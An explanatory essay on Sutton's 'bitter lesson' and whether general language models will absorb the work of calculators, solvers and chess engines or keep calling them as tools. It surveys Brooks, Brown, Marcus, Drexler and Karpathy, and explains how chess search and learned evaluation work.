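# The bitter lesson and specialised tools: will general AI models replace external solvers or keep calling them?

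## What Sutton argued, and what counts as a tool

The bitter lesson is the claim, drawn from the history of artificial intelligence research, that general methods that exploit growing computation outdo methods built on researchers' own knowledge of a subject over the long run. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), named it in a short essay in March 2019. The name has since become a slogan. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, the investor Sonya Huang told Sutton that it may be the phrase she hears most in her meetings, where people ask whether a product is "bitter lesson pilled".

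People also apply the slogan to the question of whether general models will replace specialised tools, which Sutton did not take up in the essay. A general model is a large neural network, usually a language model, that is trained on broad data and has many uses. It can try to multiply two long numbers itself or pass them to a calculator. The same choice comes up with programs that solve timetables, check proofs, play chess or simulate the weather. If general methods win in the end, the model may come to do all these jobs in its own weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets, an outcome called absorption. The alternative is delegation, or routing, in which the model sends all or part of the task to a separate program and uses the result. Whether the essay supports a forecast of absorption depends on what Sutton claimed and on what counts as a tool.

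### The argument of the essay

Sutton (2019) begins *The Bitter Lesson* with the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades in what he treats as a generalised Moore's law. He thinks most researchers nevertheless work as if their computing power will never increase. If it didn't, one of the few ways to improve a program would be to build in their knowledge of the subject. Researchers therefore do this, and they find the work satisfying because it does improve their programs.

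Progress then stalls, because built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it less able to use more computation, and time spent encoding knowledge is not spent on anything else. Meanwhile, over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the others. The lesson is bitter because researchers preferred the method that lost. Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit as computation grows: search, which works through many possibilities and their consequences, and learning, which adjusts a program from data or experience.

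Sutton finds this pattern in four fields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course some twenty years later, with the important addition that programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, against methods that built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning has since moved the field further in the same direction. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, simple solids or hand-designed image features. Modern neural networks use none of these and build in only convolution, which runs the same small detector over every part of an image,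 and a few similar assumptions.

Sutton therefore advises researchers to stop building in simple accounts of space, objects or other agents, because, he argues, the contents of minds are endlessly complex. They should build in only "meta-methods", which let a system learn such things itself. He wants agents that discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered".

Sutton himself limits how far his four histories can be generalised. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about seventy years of research and need not hold for the next seventy. Michael Nielsen, who wrote notes on the essay as an interested outsider, objects to the claim that general methods "ultimately" win, because that could mean in five years or in a hundred. He guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that a purely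 self-taught chess program of the modern kind would have lost badly in 1997 to Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov. Deep Blue combined search with about 8,000 evaluation features, many of them drawn from expert knowledge. A claim about the long run gives little guidance to someone who has to build a working system this year.

### How a language model writes, and how it calls a tool

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text.

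The weights determine the probability the network gives each possible next token. They start as random numbers. During training, an automatic procedure runs the network over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Later training rewards answers that people approve of or that pass automated checks. After that, the developers usually freeze the weights. During a conversation, the model can use anything in the preceding text, but the conversation does not change the weights, which frustrates Sutton.

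Each run of the network uses roughly the same amount of computation, whether the next token is easy or hard to get right, which makes problems that need many steps difficult. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, gets around this limit. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the text serves as scratch paper, and writing it takes more runs of the network. Patel describes models that begin a maths problem one way, write that the approach is wrong, and start over with another. All of this computation still uses only the model's own weights, however long the chain of thought becomes.

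With a tool call, some other program does part of it. The call itself is nothing exotic: as *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a study of how models learn the behaviour of unfamiliar tools, explains, the model generates it token by token like any other text. One of Anthropic's programming examples for its Claude models gives the model a calculator and asks for 1,984,135 × 9,343,116. The exchange goes like this:

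1. The application, meaning the ordinary software around the model, sends the question together with a description of the calculator: its name, its purpose and the form of input it accepts.
2. The model writes a structured request in place of an answer. The request names the calculator and contains the expression to work out. Then the model stops.
3. The application picks up the request and runs the calculator, which returns 18,538,003,464,660.
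4. The application adds this number to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model carries on from the longer text and writes a sentence giving the product.

OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, has the same five steps. Its example question is about the weather in Paris, and the result is 25 degrees. The model doesn't execute anything in either case. Anthropic's *How tool use works* adds that the model receives the tool's description and result but not its code.

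For the multiplication, the model has to recognise that a calculator would help, turn the question into an expression the calculator accepts, and report the result correctly. Turning ordinary language into the exact input a tool needs is called formalisation, and it can go wrong even when the tool works perfectly. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns that if a user asks about the weather without naming a place, the model may fill in New York because the tool needs a location. The tool then returns accurate weather for a city the user didn't ask about.

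Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, define a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the language model, where the model generates the call and its inputs. In their classification, perception tools fetch information from the world, action tools change something in it, and computation tools work out an answer. One program can do several of these. A search engine, for example, both computes which documents are relevant and fetches them.

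This sorting matters because a model could absorb only the tools that do computation. Frozen weights cannot contain today's temperature in Paris, however large the network. A model can write an email, but something else has to send it. Models will still need tools that fetch current information or act on the world, and nothing in Sutton's essay applies to them.

The definition also doesn't specify how a tool works internally. Wang and colleagues note that a tool may itself be a neural network, such as a translation model that a language model calls for a foreign sentence. In 2024 they found that such tools had not brought much benefit. They suggested that this was because the tool is usually another language model, often a smaller one, and the main model can already translate well. The harder cases are deterministic tools, such as calculators and proof checkers, which are separate programs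 that follow fixed rules and always return the same output for the same input.

### Three contrasts

Arguments about the bitter lesson and tools tend to mix up three distinctions. The first is whether a system's skill comes from human knowledge or from computation. The second is whether the system is general or specialised, meaning how many kinds of task it can handle. The third is whether the work of answering a question happens inside the language model's weights or outside them. These distinctions don't coincide, so an external program isn't necessarily hand-made or narrow.

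| System | Main source of its skill | Range of tasks | Location relative to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Human knowledge of arithmetic | Narrow | Outside |
| Constraint solver | Search, with guidance that people designed | Any problem that fits its input language | Outside |
| Chess engine | Search, now usually with a learned judgement of positions | One game | Outside |
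| Translation network used as a tool | Learning from human text | Narrow | Outside |
| Language model working alone | Learning, largely from human text | Very wide | Inside |

All four histories in Sutton's essay compare two ways of giving a machine a skill, through human knowledge or through computation. The winners were mostly specialised systems. The 1997 chess machine, for example, could not recognise speech. Sutton uses "general" to describe methods, and a general method can produce very narrow systems. Patel raised a version of this point with him, borrowed from the philosopher Toby Ord. MuZero, a game-learning system from Google DeepMind, was a general method for creating players, but each player it created could handle only its own game. Sutton replied that its developers had never aimed to build a single agent for all the games, and that the idea behind it was totally general.

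Sutton does not discuss in the essay whether one program should call another. That question hardly existed in its current form when he wrote it.

A solver is a program that searches systematically for an answer that meets stated constraints, or shows that none exists. To schedule exams so that no student sits two at once, for example, it tries assigning exams to rooms and times, works out what each assignment rules out, and backs up when it reaches a dead end. Search is one of the two methods that Sutton said scale with computation, and chess engines use it too. Someone who cites the bitter lesson to justify replacing a solver with a language model is therefore exchanging one scalable method for another. The essay doesn't settle which of them makes better use of computation on a given problem, so that has to be tested.

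The pocket calculator is harder to fit into Sutton's argument. It does almost no searching or learning; people worked out the rules of arithmetic and built them in, which looks like the habit Sutton warns against. Nielsen uses it as a counterexample, observing that nobody makes calculators or operating systems by deep learning. He argues that replying that these were never AI problems defines the difficulty away. He also cites factoring whole numbers, where better algorithms, which came from human understanding, have helped far more than faster chips.

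A better defence of Sutton comes from his own explanation of why built-in knowledge fails. Researchers' ideas about speech or vision simplified something endlessly complicated and left most of it out, so a method that could learn the rest was bound to do better eventually. But the rule for carrying a digit is complete, and more data would not improve it. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, makes a similar distinction, saying that the lesson has more force where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to put into mathematics. On this reading, Sutton's argument gives no reason to expect a learned calculator to be better than an ordinary one, though it doesn't rule out that a general model will learn to multiply anyway, along with everything else.

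Sutton's later remarks fit this reading fairly well. He told Patel that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from modelling the physical world, which a system has to learn. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he grouped games and mathematics as areas where the rules are already known, whether these are the moves in a game or the steps that Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, allows from one state of a proof to the next. He said the field still lacks a system that learns its own model of the world and then plans with it.

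Sutton is much less favourable to simulators. He thinks the world is so complex that any simulation of it is microscopic by comparison. Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder, added that agents should learn from simulators "they make themselves", because an agent can correct its own model when events contradict it, whereas a human-built simulator stays wrong until a human notices. They were talking about training, not about a model calling a simulator to answer one question. Still, Sutton's argument is a much stronger case against a traffic simulator than against a proof checker. Both are external programs with rules that people wrote, but the simulator's rules only approximate what they describe.

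### Whether language models are an example

Sutton at most half agrees with the many people who see language models as strong vindication of his essay. He told Patel that they are "clearly a way of using massive computation" but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from what people have written. He expects them to reach the limits of that text, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If this happens, it will be another instance of the bitter lesson, with language models as the losing method. By 2026 he was calling them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

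Anna Rogers (2026) raises the same issue in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. The paper separates a "soft" reading of Sutton's essay, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. Even the soft reading doesn't specify whose knowledge it means. Sutton was writing about what researchers build into their programs, and he left out the knowledge in the training data. A chess program can generate an unlimited number of games by itself, but somebody has to know the facts in a text before a model can learn them. Rogers argues that machine-made text can add examples of a format without adding new facts, and concludes that dependence on people is unavoidable for language.

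If that is right, a contest between a language model and a solver is not much like the one in Sutton's essay. The solver may even rely more purely on computation, since it reaches its answers without having seen how people solved similar problems.

Patel thought Sutton dismissed language models too quickly, and suggested starting from one and letting it learn from experience. Models trained along these lines had by then reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where an answer is right or wrong whatever people have written about it. Sutton granted that nothing in principle forbids starting with human knowledge and adding a scalable method afterwards. In practice, he said, it has always turned out badly, because people get locked into the knowledge they began with. The Olympiad result is evidence against him, at least for mathematics. He answered that mathematics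 is a special case, but that exception covers most deterministic tools, so his answer concedes the point for them. His own alternative is still a plan. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time.

### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered the essay within a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that the human contribution had moved somewhere Sutton wasn't counting it.

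Brooks's best example is convolution. People designed the front end of image-labelling networks to treat a cat in the left corner of an image the same as a cat in the right corner, so the networks don't have to learn this. Brooks thinks that learning it from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. In another example, a network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human driver makes this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red. Collecting and labelling enough images could fix it, but people would then be supplying the knowledge through the labels, and Brooks calls it sleight of hand to pretend otherwise. People also choose each network's architecture and training method.

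The rest of Brooks's case is about resources. Large networks need far more examples than a human learner and budgets that universities don't have. Chips were no longer improving as fast as before, and special chips for neural networks tie the hardware to particular designs. A self-driving car of the time used about 2,500 watts for its computing, compared with 20 for a human brain. Brooks thinks the proper lesson is to count all the resources a solution needs, including human ingenuity.

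Some of Brooks's criticism doesn't apply to what Sutton argued. Sutton named convolution in the essay as one of the few assumptions that modern vision systems keep, so he wasn't claiming that people contribute nothing. He doesn't object to ingenuity either. In the Sequoia Capital interview he said "You need fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. This answers much of what Brooks says about architectures, since Sutton wants clever designs that improve with more computation. Brooks's point about labels holds up better, and is close to what Sutton and Rogers now say about language models.

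The two sides also made different forecasts about hardware. Brooks cited reports that the time for computation on a chip to double was lengthening from one year towards twenty. Nielsen agreed that Moore's law was fading but guessed that computation per unit of cost might still grow a millionfold over the next few decades. In 2026, Sutton still expected a hundredfold gain every ten years. He has also adopted Brooks's measure, power use, and his new company, Oak Lab, is aiming for a network of a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts. Javed concedes that this is impossible with present technology, since just storing that many weights in memory would probably take more power than that.

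A commenter on Brooks's post thought both men were right, and described the trick as encoding knowledge so that it "constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions". This is hard in vision, because nobody can write down exactly which answers are incorrect. People have done it in formal mathematics by writing proof checkers, small programs that accept a formal proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic. A person or machine can use any method to find a proof that satisfies those rules.

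## The arguments for absorption and for delegation

### Three jobs a model could take over

Suppose a university schedules its exams with a solver. A language model could do the solver's work itself, producing a timetable without clashes in its own chain of thought. It could also take over the choice of tool, which a programmer would otherwise make in advance. The model would read the request, select a solver rather than a web search, and choose what to do if the solver finds no timetable. Or it could make the tool, by writing a new solver for this university's rules.

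If the model takes over the solver's function, the university can delete its solver. If the model only chooses which tool to use, the solver will probably run more often than before, because nobody has to set it up for each job. If the model writes its own tools, there will be more exact programs, but programmers will have less to do.

Many disputes about tools confuse these jobs. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop its reasoning models, sounds as if he is predicting absorption. In a June 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said that "the ideal harness is no harness". A harness, or scaffold, is hand-written software around a model that decides which tools, prompts and steps the model gets. Brown expected scaffolds to be "washed away by scale". He expected the same of routers, which send easy requests to a cheap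 model and hard ones to an expensive model, though he said he could be wrong about those.

But when a host asked about checking whether a chess move is valid, Brown said he would give the model a tool for that and let it decide whether to use it. He objected only to letting the model make an illegal move and then take it back, since a robot that breaks something can't undo it. So he wants the model to choose its tools, but is happy to leave the validity check outside it. The blogger leehanchung (2026), in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, likewise expects almost all scaffold code to "dissolve into the next generation of models". That code includes prompts, tool wrappers, retry policies and judges that decide when to stop, but no solvers or databases.

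Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also groups scaffolds with tools, but he argues the opposite case from Brown. He has argued for 25 years for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he presents Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as proof of his case. Its leaked source code contains a 3,167-line file, much of it one big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points. He also counts every case of a model running code as symbolic AI. But the IF-THEN file is a scaffold, while the code that the agent runs is a tool, so Brown could be right that the branch points will disappear even if Marcus is right that models will keep running code.

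The leak shows that Claude Code has ordinary software around the model, but it can't establish Marcus's claim that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling". To find out how much that software contributes, someone would have to keep it fixed and swap in an older model, then keep the model fixed and change the software.

### The case for absorption

The argument from history is the most popular. The economics site Econlib restated it in early 2026 and added language processing to Sutton's examples, since GPT-3 and its successors overtook programs with hand-written linguistic rules. In *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a November 2025 Scientific American article reprinted from *Nature*, Sutton concludes from this history that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

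Brown gives a more recent example. Before reasoning models existed, engineers built scaffolds, elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning out of it. OpenAI then trained reasoning models that could handle the same questions without scaffolds, and adding the scaffolds often made the results worse. This fits Sutton's pattern well, because people had written down how they thought a problem should be broken up and training produced a better method.

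The bitter lesson doesn't predict much about exact algorithms. The methods that lost in Sutton's examples were approximations, whereas a learned method can at best match a correct multiplication algorithm. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *LLMs as Parts of Systems* (2025) that Sutton's essay doesn't imply that writing and running code is a worse way to do a task than "a lot of linear algebra", which is what a neural network does. Brooker calls the basic algorithms inside solvers "pretty compute-maximalist". He grants that the heuristics guiding their search may encode how people think, and that a more computational approach could find better ones. If so, learning may replace the heuristics and leave the exact algorithms in place.

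Breunig observes a further limit on the argument in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, which is that Sutton's fields had clear goals and plentiful data. Everyone agrees on who won a game of Go, but most organisations struggle to say what they want. This is a good objection to handing over office work, but it doesn't show that models will keep needing calculators, because arithmetic has clear goals and a calculator can produce as many training examples as anyone wants.

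Another argument for absorption is that hand-designed interfaces are a bottleneck. The designer decides in advance what an interface can express, and the model has to translate the problem into that form. A model that answers the question directly avoids translation errors. Scientific American describes a test by Marcus and Doug Lenat, the founder of Cyc, a project that has been writing common sense down as logical statements since 1984. They asked GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output looked right at first, but one of its errors made the date the thing that was touching the object.

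However, GPT-3 is an old model, and newer models are much better at translating into formal languages. That weakens the argument, because scale improves a model's calls to the tool as well as its unaided answers, and the tool works correctly once the model can call it reliably.

The third premise is that training works best on the whole system at once. Training usually traces each error back through the system, and a calculator in the middle blocks this, since it has no weights to adjust and a small change to its input may change its output abruptly. This may be what Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, meant when he called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Training by reward avoids the problem because it depends only on whether the final answer was good. It can reinforce the calls that led to good answers and leave the calculator as it is, so developers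 can train the whole system without moving the calculator into the weights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Stratechery in April 2026 that the company had not at first thought of tool-calling as something to integrate deeply into training, but had since done "more and more of that".

The case for absorption is much stronger where exact methods can't finish the job. Brown built superhuman poker programs that keep track of every hand an opponent might hold. In Texas hold'em, where each player has two hidden cards, there are 1,326 possible hands. In the board game Stratego, which has 40 hidden pieces, Brown puts the number of possible arrangements at close to 40 factorial, a 48-digit number, which is too many for the poker methods. He thinks it is more valuable to work on general reasoning, and expects that a general model will one day play Magic: The Gathering, a card game with a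 lot of hidden information, at a superhuman level "out of the box". He is forecasting that a general model will do a specialised tool's job, but in games for which no exact tool exists, so the forecast gives little reason to expect the same for multiplication.

### The case for delegation

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software maker, argues for delegation in *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* (February 2026) because he considers language models broad and human-like but "not precise", and not built for "deep computation". He recalls that in 2023 it was an open question whether they would need tools at all, and he thinks the matter has become much clearer since. He proposes a single, very broad tool, the Wolfram Language, whose computed results software can insert into a model's text as the model writes. Wolfram sells this tool and has spent forty years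 building it, and his announcement includes no test comparing the same model with and without it.

In a January 2026 paper summarised by Econlib, the economist Joshua Gans gives a theoretical argument for expecting errors to persist. He treats a model's knowledge as points scattered over a landscape, with errors in the gaps between them. Scaling adds points, so the average gap shrinks. But users meet large gaps more often than the average suggests, because more questions fall into them. For example, if a line ten units long has one gap of length 1 and another of length 9, the average gap is 5. A random question falls into the longer gap nine times out of ten, so the average gap around a question is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2.

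This explains why a model with excellent average scores can keep surprising people. The explanation assumes that the model fills in answers from nearby examples. A network that had learned the procedure for multiplication would have no gaps in multiplication, and whether networks learn such procedures is an empirical question.

The argument from cost holds even if models never make mistakes. Brooker's example is a one-line program that counts the letter r in a string. A good enough language model can count letters too, but at about a million times the cost by his estimate, because it has to run its whole network for every token it writes, while a processor needs only a handful of instructions. Cheaper computation, which drives Sutton's argument, doesn't close this gap, because it makes the counting program cheaper as well. The difference hardly matters to someone who asks one such question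 a day.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a comparison on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of blocks under strict rules. With three blocks, a system that combined neural networks with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, while the best purely learned robot-control model managed 34%. With four blocks, which the systems had not seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the learned models failed completely. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. The learned models turn images and instructions into robot movements, so their failure is weak evidence of how a language model that can reason at length before it acts would perform.

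Another argument for delegation is that people can inspect a solver's work. A solver can produce a step-by-step justification of its answer, while a network's weights don't reveal why it gave the answer it did. Brooker describes a service Amazon sells in which a language model extracts rules from a company's documents and facts from a chatbot's answer, and a solver checks whether the facts are consistent with the rules. People can examine every step of that check. But the language model can make mistakes when it extracts the rules, so the solver may prove that an answer agrees with a rule the company never had.

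The least controversial argument for delegation is that frozen weights can't hold fresh data. Wolfram's company advertises continuously updated datasets, and even Brown accepts that thinking for longer won't produce a birth date that a model never learned. But this argument doesn't support delegating arithmetic to a calculator, because arithmetic doesn't require fresh data.

Many researchers broadly favour delegation. Scientific American reports that when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence polled its members in 2025, a large majority said neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and most wanted a large role for symbolic AI. The poll asked about human-level intelligence, though, which is a different question from whether a model should call a solver. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, also argue that scaling alone is not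 enough. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who says "I'll do anything that makes my robots better," finds the whole argument a distraction.

### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler based a general picture of AI on delegation in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that general intelligence can belong to a flexible system of services rather than to a single agent. Each service has its own task, and one of them develops new services. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of services.

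Four years after the report, Drexler conceded in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one general technology translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* uses invented numbers to explain why. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, all hundred cost about $1.1 trillion. Specialised models may still survive, because a compressed model for one task is cheaper to run.

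This seriously weakens the case for training a separate network for every job, but not the case for calculators, which need no training. Drexler's best argument for keeping tasks separate doesn't depend on training costs either. A complex task has a structure, and a single black box that performs the task has to recreate that structure in a form nobody can see. In his more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published on AI Prospects, he observes that systems with many components have become dominant. But many of those components are neural networks in different roles, so the spread of these systems is better evidence for dividing up work than for using exact tools.

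### Learning to use a computer

A middle position is that learning to use a computer is the general method. An office worker doesn't need a special interface for each program, and a model that can read a screen, type and write code wouldn't either. Using a computer would also give it access to calculators, solvers and databases. Few people put it quite this way, but it fits what OpenAI is doing. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman bets on text models as the route to artificial general intelligence, while the company concentrates on AI that uses people's computers for them. Altman no longer thinks of the harness and the model as "entirely separable", and expects them to merge further. He admits that this view suits his business. Even Wolfram expects developers eventually to tailor language model training to his tool.

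Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* about an early attempt there to build such a system, an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It failed because an agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. The general method worked only once developers began training such agents on top of language models, which had already learned a great deal from human text, including roughly what a web page is for.

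Karpathy also proposes keeping fewer facts in the weights. He says that training on internet text has two unrelated effects, giving the model facts and teaching it ways of solving problems. He thinks the facts are a hindrance, because models rely on what they have memorised when they should be working something out. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep a "cognitive core", perhaps as small as a billion weights, that can detect when it lacks information and look it up.

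Patel's arithmetic in the same interview shows why looking things up might work better than remembering them. The version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.07 bits of storage in the weights for each token. When the same model reads a text during a conversation, it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the conversation to working memory. He doesn't want to remove all knowledge from the weights, since a model that had to look up every basic fact couldn't reason on its own.

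Karpathy's proposal only partly supports the use of tools. He would move facts out of the model but keep "the algorithms for thought" inside. He doesn't say whether long multiplication belongs inside or outside the model.

The middle position is hard to refute because it is consistent with either outcome. If a model calls a calculator, it has learned to use a computer, and if it stops calling one, it has learned arithmetic. The disagreement is clear enough to test only when it is about the tool's function.

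### What would count against each side

Absorption of a tool's function would look doubtful if better models kept calling the tool even when they could answer without it and were penalised for each call. It would look more doubtful if their unaided accuracy still collapsed on problems longer than those in training, however large the models became. The case for delegation would be refuted only if a model working alone matched the tool at every problem size people need, at a price they would pay. Multiplying two long numbers correctly once wouldn't be enough, because the concern is rare failures among thousands of answers.

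Brown proposed a fair test for the choice of tool in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026). A router that collects answers from several models and looks for a consensus will probably beat any one of them, but it also uses more computation. It should therefore be compared with a single model that can think for longer, using the same amount of computation. If hand-written routers and scaffolds kept winning this test with each new generation of models, his forecast would be wrong.

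A year after Brown's forecast, scaffolds were still in use. The Deep View's *OpenAI’s secret weapon underneath Codex* describes the harness that runs both OpenAI's coding agent and ChatGPT Work as the company's secret sauce. Brown himself still talked about scaffolding models. An internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. People then got the public model GPT-5.5 to produce the disproof too, but they had to ask it for a list of strategies and steer it towards the promising one. Brown guessed that an automatic scaffold could do the same for $1,000 to $100,000, and that each new model might cut the cost by a factor of ten or a hundred.

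This suggests that scaffolding continues as a practice even though individual scaffolds are short-lived, because people build new ones to get more out of each new model. Some of the software also serves purposes unrelated to the model's ability. The product Altman was promoting to Stratechery handles identity, permissions and logging, and even a more capable model shouldn't decide for itself which of a company's databases it may open.

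Brown tests new models' ability to make tools by having them write poker solvers, the kind of program he built for his doctorate. Early models could do almost nothing. GPT-5.2 helped him write a solver for the final stage of a hand about five times faster than he could have alone, though he had to check its claims carefully. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 could write nearly all of a full solver with gentle steering, and models had made his old algorithms about a thousand times faster. The models were writing exact programs to play poker rather than learning to play it in their weights. When he asked them for an algorithm better than any published one, they failed, even with plenty of time.

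## Chess: search programs, learned evaluation and language models

Sutton used chess to argue that search beats built-in human knowledge. Chess is also a good case for studying whether neural networks absorb the work of specialised tools, because a chess program has separate parts, and neural networks have replaced some of them since 1997 but not others.

### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine lists every legal move in the current position. It tries each one on an internal board, lists the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. This produces a tree of positions. A part of the program called the evaluation function scores the position at the end of each branch, traditionally in hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means White is about a pawn ahead.

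The engine then passes the scores back up the tree. A position with White to move gets the highest score among the positions White can reach in one move, and a position with Black to move gets the lowest, since Black will pick whatever is worst for White. At the current position, the engine plays the move that leads to the best score for its side.

A chess engine lists the legal moves and passes scores back up the search tree exactly, but the scores are estimates unless a line of play has ended in checkmate or a draw. The engine needs an evaluation function because the tree is far too large to follow every line to the end of the game, except in simple endgames, for which tables of perfect play exist.

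A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten half-moves ahead (five by each player) means examining 35¹⁰ lines of play, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. A machine that scored a hundred million positions a second would need almost a year to score the final position of every line.

Alpha-beta pruning finds an equally good move with much less work. Suppose the engine has established that move A leaves White a pawn ahead whatever Black does. It turns to move B, and the first Black reply it tries wins a knight. B is already worse than A, and a better reply for Black would only make it worse still, so the engine drops B without looking at the other 34 replies.

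The saving is greatest when the engine tries the strongest move first in every position. It then needs only one good reply to refute each bad move, so only every second half-move multiplies the number of lines by 35. That gives 35⁵, or about 5 × 10⁷ lines. The exact minimum is about twice this, because the engine needs one set of lines to show that White can get at least a certain score and another to show that Black can prevent anything higher. This reduces the search time from the year given above to about a second.

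Pruning never makes the result worse, but how much searching it saves depends on how well the engine guesses which moves are good before searching them. An engine therefore has to estimate both which moves to search first and how good each position is.

### From Deep Blue to Stockfish's network

In 1997, Deep Blue combined a handcrafted evaluation with alpha-beta pruning and other chess heuristics, according to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026).

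In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the handwritten evaluation with a neural network. For each position, the network estimates who will win and gives every move a probability, which the search uses to decide which moves to examine first. AlphaZero also used Monte Carlo tree search instead of alpha-beta. This method builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, following moves that the network rates highly or that have done well so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. It then uses the network's estimate for the new position to update the average score of each move that led there.

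AlphaZero started with the rules of chess but no human games, and learned by playing against itself. Search with the current network usually finds a better move than the network does alone, so the network was trained to predict the moves that the search selected. It was also trained to predict the results of the games. The improved network then made the search better, and the cycle repeated.

Search still improved play after training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero with and without search. They used Elo ratings, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%. AlphaZero was rated 1992 when it used only its position estimates and 2470 with 400 steps of search per move. Search raised the rating of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same ideas, from 2418 to 2858.

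Stockfish, the leading open-source engine of the older type, got its own neural network in 2020. The design comes from Yu Nasu's 2018 work on shogi (Japanese chess) and is very small, because the engine has to run it on a huge number of positions. A move changes only a few squares, so to save time the program adjusts the network's first-layer totals from the previous position instead of recomputing them. Ruoss and colleagues report that this network learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish, whose evaluation used human chess heuristics.

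The rest of the engine stayed, including alpha-beta search, which Stockfish 17 still relies on according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). This fits Sutton's argument, since a learned network replaced the handwritten evaluation and search remained. But the change didn't involve a general model, because Stockfish's network can only score chess positions.

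### Playing without search

Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether a large enough network could also do without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess, with about 530 million positions. For every legal move in each position, they ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion labelled examples and would have taken a single processor 8,864 days.

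They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on these labels. The largest had 270 million weights. Given a position and a candidate move, the network predicts which of 128 bands, from 0% to 100%, Stockfish's estimate falls into. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the best forecast, without searching through the opponent's possible replies.

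This network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 88.9% for a version with 9 million weights. Memorisation can't explain these results, because new games soon reach positions that no training game contained, and only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training.

Against other programs the network did much worse, with a rating of 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups of players are hard to compare, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Its teacher, a version of Stockfish that had to divide its time equally among the moves, was rated 2713 against programs. Stockfish was rated 2940 when it had about the same total time, 1.5 seconds, but couldDivide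 it freely. The network would score two or three points in a hundred games against that stronger version.

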